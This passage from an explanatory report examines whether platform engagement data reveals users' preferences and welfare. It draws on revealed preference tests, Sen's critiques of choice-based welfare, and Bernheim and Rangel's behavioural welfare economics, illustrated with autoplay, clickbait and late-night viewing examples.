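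Aprem and Krishnamurthy also tested a case with only two goods, using a fantasy stock market that Yahoo ran in 2005. Players traded shares in technologies according to how many people were searching for them. The researchers took the search scores for WiFi and WiMAX as prices and the shares' trading prices as quantities. The data for April violated the axiom, but satisfied it once the researchers allowed tastes to change on 18 April, about when Intel announced a WiMAX chip. That explanation is sensible, and because they permitted only one change of a simple form, the data could still have failed the revised test.

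The most ambitious attempt is *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior* (Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak, 2019). It drops the assumption that people know everything about their options and uses the theory of rational inattention, in which attention takes effort and people allocate it optimally. A viewer could read the description and comments before deciding whether a video is worth her time. She stops looking when learning more would take more effort than it is worth, then takes the option that seems best. She will sometimes pick a poor video, but her choices can still be consistent.

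The analyst observes neither what she noticed nor what noticing cost her, yet he can still test the theory. Her actions must satisfy two conditions for some utility function:

- Given what her actions imply she knew, no other action would have served her better on average.
- She could not have raised her total utility by swapping the ways she paid attention between one kind of decision and another.

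The second condition serves the same purpose as the ban on cycles in the generalised axiom. *Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention* (2021) later showed how the two kinds of test are related, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) restates the attention test as a set of inequalities that can also be used to estimate utility.

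Hoiles and colleagues applied the test to about 140,000 YouTube videos from 2007 to 2015. They split the videos into 18 categories, such as gaming and music, and treated all the users who engaged with a category as one decision-maker. In their model, this group might or might not notice whether a video had passed 10,000 views after a day. Its "action" was one of six combinations: many or few comments, with a negative, neutral or positive balance of likes and dislikes.

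Ten of the 18 categories passed, and they contained 90 per cent of the videos. The other eight came close. Hoiles and colleagues conclude that YouTube users are roughly rationally inattentive and prefer to comment on popular videos. But when they dropped the condition on attention costs, all 18 categories passed, so the first condition alone ruled out none of them. When they required attention to have the cost that economists most often assume, only two of the 153 possible pairs of categories passed.

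They also report that the fitted utility functions predict commenting with 83 per cent accuracy. The model correctly predicts whether videos get many or few comments in 15 of 18 cases, which cover popular and unpopular videos in nine categories. Predicting many comments for popular videos and few for unpopular ones, without a utility function, is correct in 16 cases.

More people see a popular video, so it will collect more comments even if nobody prefers commenting on popular videos. By treating a crowd as one person, Hoiles and colleagues interpreted this difference in audience size as a preference. The curve they fit to their data implies about 76 comments on a video with 10,000 views and about 4,400 on one with a million, so people comment less per view on the popular video.

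### Which signals come closest

Some actions that a platform records are much closer to choices than watch time is. In the table, "subscription" means following a channel for free.

| Signal | Does it take a deliberate act? | Does the company know the options? | Does the user know what she is choosing? | Does the cost vary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | Yes, though often a hasty one | It knows what it served, not what she noticed | Only the headline or thumbnail | Hardly |
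| Watch time under autoplay | Not to continue | Partly; stopping has alternatives it can't see | The current video, but not the next | No, a minute costs a minute |
| Search | Yes | No, she could have typed anything | She knows what she is after, not what she will find | Hardly |
| Subscription | Yes to start, no to remain | Partly | The channel's past videos, not its future ones | No |
| Payment | Yes, except for automatic renewals | Its own prices, and rivals' if it looks them up | Often, after a trial or earlier use | Yes, when prices change |
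| Return after days away | Usually, unless a notification prompted it | No | Mostly, from earlier visits | Yes, but the log doesn't show what else she had to do |
| Changing a setting | Yes | Yes, usually two or three options | Usually, if the label is clear | Hardly |

Payment comes closest to the choices of Samuelson's shopper, because a company can vary the price and see who still buys. A setting has a few known options and takes effort to change, so a user who turns autoplay off has given good evidence that she wants it off. Leaving it on is not good evidence that she wants it on, as the Netflix participants who disliked autoplay but had left it on show. Searches are useful because the request comes from the user, although the company still decides the order of the results. The signals that best meet the conditions are also the rarest. A viewer may change a setting once a year, while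 the app records her watch time every evening.

### Opening the app

Someone who defends engagement as a measure of preference can concede most of this and reply that nobody made the user open the app. She has used it hundreds of times, so she keeps coming back knowing about the autoplay and the late nights.

The model by Kleinberg and colleagues makes this reply precise. In its full version, the user has an impulsive side that sometimes carries her on to the next item without deliberation. Her deliberate side decides whether to visit, taking into account the time she will lose to impulse. If she predicts that loss correctly, she visits only when she expects the whole visit to be worth more than the alternative. Her repeated visits are then evidence that the app does her more good than harm, by her own deliberate standards.

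They are evidence about the whole visit, however, and companies use engagement to make decisions about its parts. Suppose her first twenty minutes are worth 10 to her, compared with whatever else she would be doing, and the next hour is worth −6. The visit is worth 4, so she opens the app. If the company keeps her for another half hour worth −3, the visit is still worth 1 and she still opens the app. Watch time has risen by more than a third, but she is worse off. She stays away only when the losses exceed 10, so her visits show that she expects to come out ahead, but not by how much.

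The Netflix experiment gives some support to treating the two decisions separately. Turning autoplay off made sessions much shorter, but the researchers found no clear change in how long people waited before coming back.

The reply also assumes that people open the app deliberately, and often they don't. *Self Regulation Costs of Social Media among Polish and Cambodian Students* distinguishes the hours students spend on social media from "automatic entries", when a cue triggers the habit of checking and they open an app with no purpose in mind. Someone who opens an app forty times a day because her phone buzzes has not weighed up each visit. If she deletes the app for a fortnight and then reinstalls it, she has probably made a decision, but only about whether to have it at all.

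## Why did Sen deny that choice reveals welfare, and what has been replied?

In a series of papers between 1973 and 1997, Amartya Sen argued that choices do not show what is good for the chooser, because people choose for many reasons and their own welfare is only one of them. His argument would apply even if a platform knew what each user could have picked, and each user chose deliberately and knew what she was getting.

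### Keeping to a code

Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, used the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle from game theory. The police hold two partners in crime in separate cells and offer both the same deal. In a common version, the sentences are:

| | He stays silent | He confesses |
|---|---|---|
| She stays silent | 2 years each | She gets 20 years, he goes free |
| She confesses | She goes free, he gets 20 years | 10 years each |

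Each prisoner gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does. If each thinks only of their own sentence, they will both serve ten years when they could have served two.

Now suppose both prisoners stay silent because neither will inform on a friend. An analyst who infers preferences from choices sees that one of them could have gone free but took two years instead. He has to conclude that she likes prison, or that she cares about her partner's sentence as well as her own. She may care about her partner, but she may also care only about her own sentence and still follow a rule against informing. If both prisoners act, in Sen's words, "as if they are maximizing a different welfare function" (quoted in Silva-Leander, 2011, *Revealed Meta-Preferences*), each does better by their actual welfare function, but anyone who infers what they want from their behaviour will be misled.

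Something similar can happen on a small video channel funded by advertising. Each regular viewer would most like to skip the adverts while everyone else watches them. But if they all skip, the channel will close, and they would all rather watch the adverts than lose it. Some of them watch because they think that's fair. The platform records them watching car insurance adverts to the end, which makes them look very interested in car insurance.

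Sen accepted that choices often reveal preferences. But an economist has to assume that they do, and Sen thought the whole value of Samuelson's approach for welfare economics depended on that assumption.

### Loyalty

Sen (1977) complained in *Rational Fools* that economists can define a person's interests so that she furthers them whatever she does. They see her choose x over y, declare that she prefers x, and call the numbers that represent this preference her utility. As long as she is consistent, she then maximises her own utility, whether she is an egoist, a "raving altruist" or a class militant. Sen thought this approach presumes too little, because there are other ways to learn about people's preferences and welfare than watching them choose, and too much, because a choice may be a compromise between personal welfare and other things.

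Sen distinguished two ways in which concern for other people affects what someone chooses. In *sympathy*, the concern does this by affecting her own welfare. If hearing about torture makes her ill, she sympathises with the victims, and helping them may make her feel better. In *commitment*, the concern need not affect her welfare. The news may not make her ill, but she thinks torture is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it. In the clearest cases of commitment, she chooses an option that she expects to leave her worse off than another available one.

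Sen illustrated the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first boy protests that this is unfair, the second asks which apple he would have taken. The first boy says the small one, and the second replies that he has no reason to complain, since that is the one he got. The first boy would have no complaint if he would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because his friend's pleasure meant more to him than the extra fruit. He is cross because he would have taken it out of politeness. He would have made the same choice from either motive, but the small apple would have been the better outcome for him only if he had acted from sympathy.

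A similar problem arises when a woman watches all forty minutes of a friend's first stand-up routine. She may be delighted to see him do well, or she may find it dull and watch because she thinks friends should. In either case, the platform records forty minutes of viewing and recommends more amateur comedy.

Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, argues that a choice is a commitment because of the person's reason for making it, not because of how much welfare they expect from it. The loyal friend may turn out to enjoy the routine, so an analyst can't find the committed choices by looking for regrets.

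Sen later divided the economist's account of selfish choice into three assumptions, which Osmani sets out in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*. This report adds the viewers in the table.

| Assumption | Meaning | A viewer who breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-centred welfare | Her welfare depends only on her own consumption and the rest of her own life | She feels better because her friend's routine went well |
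| Self-welfare goal | Her only goal is her own welfare | She sits through the routine to help his career |
| Self-goal choice | Only her own goals guide her choices | She lets the adverts run, though skipping them would serve her goals better |

The economist Gary Becker built altruism into standard models by dropping the assumption of self-centred welfare and keeping the other two. This barely weakens the inference from choice to welfare, because a sympathetic person who pursues her own welfare will still choose what is best for her. The inference does need the two assumptions that Becker kept.

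People also have opinions about their own preferences. Someone may rank celebrity gossip above documentaries and wish that she didn't. According to *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), the economist John Harsanyi had already described people as having two rankings, one ethical and one subjective, but gave no way to decide between them when they conflict. Sen added a ranking of rankings, or meta-ranking, in which a person orders possible preferences by how much she would like to have them. If someone watches gossip every night, her viewing is excellent evidence of the ranking she acts on, but it doesn't show whether she would choose to have that ranking.

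### The last apple

The arguments so far concern what consistent choices reveal. Sen (1993) later attacked consistency itself, arguing in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's aims, values or norms.

His best-known example, which Bossert and Suzumura (2008) quote in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, is set at a dinner table. One apple remains in the fruit basket, and a guest who would like it takes nothing, out of good manners. Had there been two apples, she would have taken one. In symbols, let x be taking nothing, y one apple and z the other, and let C stand for what she chooses from a menu:

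C({x, y}) = {x}

C({x, y, z}) = {y}

She picks x over y when only those two are available, but y over x when z is also available. This violates the weak axiom, although her tastes and manners have not changed. Economists call such choices menu-dependent because the menu affects how she ranks the options.

A shared streaming account can produce the same pattern. Suppose a family's subscription limits how many people can watch at once. On Saturday one stream is available, so the mother leaves it for her children and reads. On Sunday two are available, and she takes one. An analyst who knows only that she turned down a stream on Saturday and took one on Sunday will think she has changed her mind.

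Sen's other example involves information rather than manners. A man would rather accept a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea than stay at home. But when the acquaintance offers him a choice of tea or cocaine, he stays at home. He wouldn't have taken the cocaine, but the offer has changed his idea of the household. Sen called what a person can learn from a menu its epistemic value. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had noticed in 1957 that restaurant customers similarly judge the kitchen partly by dishes they don't intend to order.

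People also judge a feed by what else it offers. A user with a bad back opens an app, finds a physiotherapist's exercise video and watches it. A week later, she finds the same video between two clips selling miracle cures. She doesn't want the cures, but she now knows what kind of app she is using, and she closes it. This violates the weak axiom, because she first chose the exercises over leaving and then chose leaving over the exercises. An engineer who looks only at how each video performs will wrongly conclude that the exercise video made her leave.

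Consistent choices also do not prove that somebody is pursuing an aim sensibly, because a person who always picked the option she valued least would satisfy every axiom of consistency.

### Picking a thing and being given it

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen imagined a guest at a garden party who can see which chair is the most comfortable. She would be delighted if the host put her in it, but she won't rush to take it herself. Sen calls sitting in the chair a *culmination outcome*. A *comprehensive outcome* also includes how she came to sit there. An analyst who looks only at culmination outcomes will see her take a less comfortable chair and conclude that she prefers it.

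This suggests another reading of Sam Lessin's example, in which a man would love a crass video but be ashamed to click on it. On Sen's account, the man would like to see the video but would dislike having picked it. If TikTok plays it unasked, he may be better off, like the guest whose host gives her the good chair. But his clicks and his autoplay minutes then reflect preferences between different comprehensive outcomes, and a company that adds them up mixes two kinds of preference. He might also prefer an app that waits for him to ask, and his viewing minutes can't show whether he does.

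A person may also choose without having a ranking. Economists usually assume that the chosen option is at least as good as every other. As Osmani explains, Sen requires only that no other option is better. The difference matters when people can't compare their options. A man with one free evening may be unable to say whether ringing his mother or watching a film would be better. If he presses play because he has to do something, his choice shows that he didn't rank the call above the film, but an analyst can't conclude from it that he prefers films.

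### Redescribing the options

Many economists answer that Sen has miscounted the options. Taking the last apple and taking one of two are different options, so they should be described differently. Once they are, the guest no longer contradicts herself. Bossert and Suzumura similarly distinguish two kinds of tea invitation. They suppose that the man who refused tea prefers tea in a cocaine-free house to staying at home, and staying at home to tea in a house where people take cocaine. The original invitation left him hoping for the first kind of house, and the offer of cocaine ended that hope without changing his preferences.

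These are sensible explanations, but an analyst can make almost any record of choices consistent in the same way, by describing each option as an item together with the menu it came from. A gardening video offered beside football then becomes a different option from the same video offered beside cookery. A violation of the weak axiom requires two options that both appear on each of two menus, and under these descriptions no option appears on two different menus. People can then contradict themselves only if they face exactly the same menu twice. But their choices also carry no information about menus they have not yet faced. Few people see the same feed twice, so a platform that described options this way could learn almost nothing from yesterday's session.

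The analyst therefore has to decide which differences between menus make the same item a different option. Hudík, in *When x Becomes x′*, notes that choice theorists have no systematic way to decide this and rely on intuition and modelling skill. For example, the presence of a second apple matters only if the chooser is too polite to take the last one. To know whether she is, the analyst has to find out about her values, as Sen said.

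Bossert and Suzumura offer a more disciplined repair. They leave the options unchanged and add a list of what a norm forbids, in which each entry pairs a menu with an option that a person must not take from it. Her choices count as rational if some ranking puts each chosen option at least as high as everything else that was *permitted*. For the dinner guest, the only entry is that she must not take y from {x, y}. With one apple in the basket, she is only allowed to take nothing, so her choice reveals no preference. With two, she is free to take nothing but takes an apple, which suggests that she likes apples. This is surely right, although her first choice seemed to show the opposite.

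However, their theorems allow any list of prohibitions, so an unscrupulous analyst could wait until she has chosen and then forbid everything she left behind, and every possible record would pass. The method is informative only if the analyst knows the norm from a source other than her choices. For the streaming account, he would have to ask the mother or know something about families.

### Making it true by definition

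The economists Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) took a stricter view in *The Case for Mindless Economics*. They wrote, in a passage Hausman quotes, that "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonymous in standard economics. They also use "welfare" only as a name for what people choose. Sen's examples don't refute this position. If the prisoner stays silent, then silence has the higher utility for her by definition, whatever her reasons.

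A study of how people feel after three hours of scrolling can't refute it either. An economist writing on Econlib (2006) grants that if two fields have entirely different subjects, neither can contradict the other, just as no discovery about the common cat could disprove a theorem about prime numbers. But he complains that Gul and Pesendorfer come close to making economics separate by definition. If they do succeed, economic claims about choice can't refute claims about how people feel, or support them. When Zuckerberg says that people use stuff that's valuable for them, he means to reassure people who worry about what the product is doing to its users. If "valuable" only means "chosen", his statement doesn't address that worry.

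The definition may be good enough for an economist who only wants to predict purchases, but economists probably don't keep to it. Hausman thinks Gul and Pesendorfer misdescribe the practice of their own profession, which needs a notion of preference that it can't define by choice. Schipper (2009) argues that standard economics has content that no general choice procedure could reveal, and that economists make meaningful use of evidence other than choice.

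### What the chooser had in mind

Hausman understands preferences as states of mind. A person's preference can then reflect everything she cares about, including loyalty and fairness. On this view, the woman who sat through her friend's routine did prefer to watch it, all things considered.

This meets one of Sen's objections, but if preference covers every motive, a choice is better evidence of preference while a preference is worse evidence of welfare. The reverse is true if preference covers only the person's own good. Inferring welfare from choice requires both the step from choice to preference and the step from preference to welfare, so neither definition saves the inference. Silva-Leander makes a similar objection to older attempts to broaden the word "preference", arguing that once it includes anything a person might seek, an economist can learn little from it about what is good for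 that person.

Beliefs cause a separate problem, as with Norma, who took the box of pears because she thought it held bananas. If an analyst has to know what people believe before he can say what they prefer, revealed preference seems to have brought back the psychology that Samuelson wanted to remove. The philosopher Johanna Thoma replied in her 2021 article *In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory* that the analyst must know something about the chooser's mind, but only enough to describe the options as the chooser sees them. He can then still treat preference as a pattern in her behaviour, and report that Norma preferred what she took to be bananas over apples.

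Thoma's argument seems right, and it suits engagement data reasonably well. Someone who clicks on "Doctors finally explain back pain" prefers the explanation she expects from the headline. But a company's log contains only the video she got, so the company still has to find out what she expected. Thoma's defence also does not extend to welfare, since Norma's choice reveals a preference for bananas even though she ends up eating a pear.

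### Preference as evidence

*Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (2009), by Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson, is probably the best reply to Sen. They say that preferences are evidence of welfare when people are choosing for their own benefit, are well informed, and are competent judges of what benefits them. They deny that getting what you prefer is itself welfare. An economist can use the evidence without first settling what welfare consists of.

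On this view, some engagement is good evidence. Suppose a woman finishes the first month of an online language course and pays for a second. She is buying it for herself, she knows what the lessons are like, and there is no sign that she judges such things badly, so her payment is a good reason to think the course is worth the money to her. But the friend who sat through the comedy routine was not choosing for her own benefit, a man who watches health videos full of wrong advice is not well informed, and someone on a third hour of clips at one in the morning may be too tired to judge. All of these cases can leave the same kind of record, so the company needs other evidence to tell them apart.

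The view is less neutral about welfare than it looks, because assessing how well a person judges her own good requires some idea of what her good is. A hedonist would check whether she predicts her enjoyment accurately, while an objective-list theorist would check whether she gives enough weight to friendship and knowledge. The two could therefore disagree about whether the same user is competent.

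Silva-Leander tries to quantify how strongly a choice indicates welfare when motives are mixed. Let U mean that the chosen option was better for the person's own utility, and M that it was better by her moral or other reasoned standards. He assumes that at least one of these holds, so P(U or M) = 1. With no other information, he treats them as equally likely, so P(U) = P(M). Since P(U) + P(M) can't be less than P(U or M), each must be at least one half, which means there is at least an even chance that the person chose what was better for her own utility.

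Even this modest claim depends on strong assumptions. The equal probabilities express ignorance about her motives and are not a finding about a platform's users. Silva-Leander also assumes that a person never picks one option and rejects another that ranks higher by either her interests or her principles. If her interests favour one option and her principles the other, he assumes she is willing to choose either, which excludes the prisoner who gives up her freedom to keep to a code.

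### Learning to want less

Someone can be well informed and choose for her own benefit, and still want too little. Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, describes a man who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but content with his lot because of religion, propaganda or cultural pressure. Sen doesn't think this man is doing well just because he is satisfied. Philosophers call wants that have shrunk to fit a person's circumstances *adaptive preferences*.

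A deaf viewer who used to look for science lectures might give up because the captions are so bad, and watch cookery clips instead, which she can follow without sound. Her record is consistent, and she does prefer the clips to lectures she can't follow. But her record doesn't show that she isn't interested in science, or that the platform serves her well. If the platform improves its captions, she may go back to the lectures. But after enough years she may ignore the lectures even when the captions are perfect, and then her choices will no longer show what she lost.

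Adapting to circumstances is not always a loss. A runner with bad knees who comes to love swimming has adapted too, and nobody thinks she is deceiving herself. To distinguish her from Sen's contented labourer, an observer needs a view about what a decent life contains, or at least about how people came to want what they do. A hedonist might also say that the labourer's contentment is real and good for him, and that the problem is the rest of his situation.

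Sen makes a further point in the same lectures that applies directly to a company that compares this year's engagement with last year's. A person's ranking of two things can stay the same while she gets less out of both. Suppose a user's enjoyment of an app's old and new feeds, on some scale, is as follows:

| | Old feed | New feed |
|---|---|---|
| Last year | 6 | 7 |
| This year | 3 | 4 |

She would choose the new feed in either year. The company introduces it between the two years, and a test confirms that she prefers it. But she got 6 from the app last year and gets 4 now, perhaps because she has grown tired of short videos or her friends have left. Her choices correctly show that the new feed is better for her than the old one would be today, but not that she is better off than she was last year. She may even use the app more if this year's alternatives have also become duller.

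### Capabilities

Sen himself proposed looking at what people are able to do and be, which he calls their *capabilities*. A person who is fasting and a person who is starving may eat the same amount, but the one who is fasting could have eaten. Likewise, two people who each spend three hours an evening on the same app have matching logs, but their capabilities differ if one turned down a dinner invitation and the other can't leave the house and gets no calls.

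Sgarro and Ramachandran apply this idea to platforms. They argue that a man scrolling through his feed may not consider scrolling part of a good life, and that the company has shaped the preference it claims to serve. They call endless scrolling an "unfreedom" because algorithms keep narrowing his feed to what he has already responded to, and because he can't easily take his contacts to another platform. They also reject the usual remedy of asking users how satisfied they are, because someone who has got used to poor eyesight or a bad connection may report being as content as everyone else.

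"Unfreedom" is a strong word to use about someone who can put down his phone. Most viewers in the Netflix autoplay experiment also said they felt in control, although people who have adapted to a product might say that anyway. The argument is stronger when applied to what a company should measure. A company that counted only minutes watched would have no reason to care that people who disliked autoplay had left it on. If it cared about users' capabilities, it would check whether they could find the switch, which researchers can test.

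The serious difficulty is how to weigh one capability against another. Sen can rank one design above another without any weights if it gives people more of something valuable and no less of anything else, as better captions probably would. But a chronological feed might make it easier to keep up with friends and harder to discover strangers, and then somebody has to decide how much each is worth. Silva-Leander reports that the economist Martin Ravallion makes this complaint about poverty and development indices that draw on Sen's work. Ravallion says economists have a theory to justify using market prices as weights in national income, but nothing comparable for the weights in these indices. Silva-Leander, who is sympathetic to Sen, thinks the complaint is fair.

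Sen has declined to supply a complete set of weights and leaves them to public discussion. Sgarro and Ramachandran agree, and think this approach suits social media best, because citizens have a claim to decide how they deal with one another but no such claim over most products. But a ranking system needs weights before it can show anyone a post. Until the public discussion has taken place, company employees will have to choose them, and one of the best arguments for relying on engagement was that it would avoid this.

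## When a person's choices conflict, which ones should count?

Someone who sets a twenty-minute timer in the morning and watches for an hour at night has made two conflicting choices, and an analyst can't defer to both. Sen would look beyond her choices to her values or capabilities. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, an economist then at the California Institute of Technology, asked how much an analyst can still learn about welfare from choices when some of them conflict.

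Economists often say that choices matter because they reveal what a person wants. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) do not rely on this claim, and suggest that choices may deserve respect simply because the person made them. The practical advantage is that an analyst can use inconsistent choices without first settling what psychology produced them.

### A ranking that allows for conflict

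In this framework, a choice situation (X, d) consists of a menu X and a frame d. The frame is a feature of the situation that can change what a person chooses but isn't part of what she gets, such as the time at which she chooses, the order of a list, or which option takes effect if she does nothing. C(X, d) is the set of options she would be willing to choose from that menu in that frame.

The analyst then decides which choice situations to take guidance from. Together they make up the welfare-relevant domain, G. He can leave some out, but he should say why. Finally, he ranks the options by a single rule:

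x P* y if and only if, in every situation (X, d) in G where x and y are both on the menu, y is not in C(X, d)

The unambiguous choice relation, P*, ranks x above y if a person never chooses y when she could have had x. If all her choices in the domain are consistent, P* is the same as the ordinary revealed-preference ranking.

Bernheim illustrates this with fruit. Norma always chooses an apple when there is one, and never chooses an orange when there is anything else. Her choice between a pear and a banana depends on the frame. P* therefore ranks the apple first and the orange last, but doesn't rank the pear and the banana against each other. Swapping her orange for a banana makes her better off, but the analyst can't say whether swapping her pear for a banana does. This doesn't mean she is indifferent between the two, since she may care a great deal each time she chooses.

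P* can leave some pairs of options unranked, but it can't contain a cycle. Suppose it ranked tea above coffee, coffee above cocoa and cocoa above tea, and someone offered her all three. She could not choose coffee because tea is available, cocoa because coffee is available, or tea because cocoa is available. She would have nothing left to choose, but the framework assumes that she chooses something from every menu. If she can refuse all the drinks, refusing is one of the options on the menu. The same argument rules out longer cycles.

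The proof requires G to contain every finite menu in at least one frame. If an analyst kept only her choices between pairs of drinks, those choices could still form a circle. No platform has observed a user choosing from every possible menu, so in practice the analyst has to use a model of her behaviour to predict the choices he hasn't seen.

Bernheim and Rangel also prove that P* is the most discerning criterion that never overrules choice, meaning that no other such criterion ranks options that P* leaves unranked. A criterion overrules choice if it ranks something else on the menu above an option that she would choose there, in a frame that counts. A criterion that ranks nothing never does this, but it is useless. Suppose a rival criterion ranks x above y and P* does not. Then there is some situation in G where she chooses y although x is available, so the rival overrules her choice.

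Suppose a shopper picks strawberry jam whenever the shop has only one other flavour, but buys nothing when it has thirty. Under P*, buying nothing may be the best she can do from thirty jams, because that is what she chose. Strawberry may also be the best, because she picks it over every alternative when there are only two flavours. Similarly, if a subscriber scrolls through three hundred films and closes the app, the company shouldn't conclude that she would rather watch nothing.

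### Twenty minutes or sixty

Now suppose that our viewer's options for the evening are twenty minutes of video or sixty, and that she chooses deliberately on both occasions:

| Frame | Menu | She chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Morning, setting a timer | 20 or 60 minutes | 20 |
| Night, with autoplay running | 20 or 60 minutes | 60 |

If both choices count, P* does not rank twenty minutes against sixty, because she has picked each over the other. If the analyst drops the night choice from the domain, twenty ranks above sixty, and if he drops the morning choice instead, the ranking reverses.

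He can still draw a conclusion without discarding any of her choices. Suppose she never chooses to watch for three hours, in either frame, when a shorter session is available. Both twenty and sixty minutes then rank above three hours. If the company redesigns the app so that she can't easily stop before midnight, it has made her worse off, judged by her own choices, whether her morning or night choices are the better guide.

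But the company probably wants to know about the sixty minutes. Bernheim and Rangel give an argument for each side. Her morning choice may deserve more weight because she is away from the videos then, so whatever makes her lose control at night isn't affecting her. But her evening choice may deserve more weight because perhaps she appreciates how good it is to lie on the sofa only when she is lying on it, and in the morning thinks about her evening too much like a manager. Bernheim notes that many cultures value living in the moment, and that dying people don't tend to wish they had spent longer at the office. He wonders whether economists who always favour the long view are "successful workaholics" who want others to be like them.

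More data on her choices won't settle this. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, makes the point with a standard model of people who change their minds as a temptation gets closer. In this model, a person gives full weight to what she feels now and multiplies everything later by a fraction, β. (The model usually includes a second, steadier discount for delay, which the example leaves out.) Say that the extra forty minutes are worth 6 to her while she watches, that the tiredness costs her 10 the next day, and that β is ½. The value she places on staying up is then:

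- at night: 6 − ½ × 10 = 1, so she keeps watching
- in the morning: ½ × 6 − ½ × 10 = −2, so she sets the timer

One interpretation is that β is a bias. Staying up really gains her 6 and loses her 10, but she is irrationally drawn to whatever is immediate, and she would be better off stopping at twenty minutes. Another is that her concern really halves with each step into the future, but she worries irrationally about anything more than one step away. Seen from the morning, tonight is one step away and tomorrow is two, so staying up is really worth ½ × 6 − ¼ × 10 = 0.5. On this view, she would be better off with sixty minutes, so the timer is a mistake.

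These two accounts predict the same choices on every occasion, so we couldn't distinguish them from any record of her behaviour. Bernheim lists three more that fit equally well. In one, a far-sighted planner and a short-sighted "doer" within her bargain over what she does.

If the analyst asks her which choice should count, her answer may depend on when he asks. At lunch, she is away from the videos, as she was when she set the timer. Bernheim and Rangel point out that a choice between choices is one more choice situation, and that adding situations to the domain can never make P* rank more pairs. Her answer resolves the conflict only if the analyst gives it priority over her other choices. If he asks her whether it should have priority, he needs a reason to give priority to that second answer.

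Counting the choices doesn't work either. If she sets the timer once and overrides it on three hundred nights, a company could say that she chose to keep watching by three hundred to one. But she may have set the timer only once because it repeats every day, and an analyst can get almost any total by changing how the mornings and nights are divided up. She may also have been thinking most clearly when she made the rarer choice.

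### What counts as a mistake

An analyst who wants to drop a choice therefore needs a reason other than the conflict itself. Dropping it as a mistake is circular if he defines a mistake as a choice that goes against the person's true preferences, and then infers those preferences from the choices that aren't mistakes.

In 2016 Bernheim proposed a solution based on a distinction between two kinds of judgement. A *direct judgement* is about things a person cares about for their own sake, while an *indirect judgement* is about what will lead to those things. When Norma took the box of pears because she thought it held bananas, her direct judgement about fruit was sound, but her indirect judgement about the boxes was wrong. If she ultimately wants a state of mind, such as feeling satisfied, even choosing a banana involves an indirect judgement, though someone who has eaten plenty of bananas will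 usually get it right.

Bernheim then replaced the three premises of standard welfare economics with two:

- Each person is the best judge of her own well-being in her direct judgements, and in her indirect judgements when they are correctly informed.
- When people choose, they try to benefit themselves by picking what they judge to be best for them.

Bernheim no longer assumes that people have coherent, stable preferences, and he doubts that they carry a complete ranking in their heads. At any moment, he says, he might be worried about money, pleased about work and irritated by a mosquito bite, without any overall sense of how well he is doing. He has to combine these feelings when he makes a choice, and the weight he gives each may depend on what the situation brings to mind. The viewer may likewise give more weight to sleep in the morning and to comfort at night, so her choices at both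 times could express what she thinks is best for her.

On this view, a choice is a mistake if it meets two conditions. First, the person's understanding of her options, or of what they lead to, is inconsistent with the information available to her. Second, she would choose a different option in a setting where she did not misunderstand. The second condition is needed because people sometimes make the right choice for the wrong reason.

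Bernheim's clearest example is an American in London who looks left, sees nothing and steps in front of a bus coming from the right. He knows that the British drive on the left, but isn't thinking about it, and he would probably thank anyone who pulled him back. An observer can call this a mistake without a theory of what the pedestrian wants from life, because he thought the road was clear and he waits on the kerb when he notices a bus.

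Regret alone is weak evidence that a choice was a mistake. If Norma opens her box and says she wishes she had taken the other one, she may just feel differently now. But if she says she forgot there were pears in it, she has identified a misunderstanding. Similarly, "I wish I'd gone to bed" doesn't show that an evening of video was a mistake, but "I thought it was still half past nine" is some evidence that it was.

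Researchers can also test understanding directly. Bernheim describes an experiment he ran with Ambuehl and Lusardi on whether financial education helps people. They offered people pairs of equivalent investments. For instance, $10 earning compound interest of 6 per cent a day grows to about $24 in 15 days, so it was paired with a plain promise of $24 in 15 days. If someone would pay $15 for the first and $20 for the second, and fails a test on compound interest, the researchers have grounds to drop the first valuation and keep the second. At a price of $17, he would turn down the first investment and lose $3 of value, judging by the $20 he would pay for the second.

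The lessons taught people much about compound interest and moved their valuations in the expected direction, but did not make them better off overall. People responded to the motivational parts of the lessons rather than the substance. Similarly, if people scroll less after a campaign against late-night scrolling, the campaign may have corrected a misunderstanding, or it may just have nagged them.

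Bernheim applies the same standard to a study by Chetty, Looney and Kroft, who found that shoppers buy less when price tags include sales tax. They concluded that shoppers make mistakes when the tags leave it out, but their survey showed that shoppers knew about the tax. Perhaps seeing it on the tag makes people resent paying the government, which would change their priorities, not their understanding. For the same reason, the Netflix experiment doesn't establish that viewing under autoplay is a mistake. The researchers would have to show that viewers misunderstood something when autoplay was on.

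### Clickbait, autoplay and habit

Bernheim's definition applies fairly easily to online platforms, though he doesn't discuss them. To use the table, the analyst has to be able to find out what the user was thinking.

| What she does | What she misunderstands | Does the choice count? |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on "Doctors finally explain back pain" and gets a mattress advert | What the link leads to | Not if she would have skipped the advert had she known |
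| Watches past her limit, thinking it is 9.30 when it is 10.15 | The time | Not if seeing the clock would have stopped her |
| Watches past her limit, sure that she'll be fine tomorrow, though she never is | How she will feel | Not if a correct forecast would have changed her mind |
| Watches past her limit, knowing the time and how she will feel | Nothing | Yes |
| Sets a timer for twenty minutes, wrongly expecting that to be enough to unwind | What twenty minutes will do for her | Not if she would have set it for longer had she known |
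| Opens an app while thinking about something else | What she is doing | Not if she would have left it closed on noticing |
| Keeps checking for messages, knowing that there won't be any | Nothing | Yes, unless the analyst adds another test |

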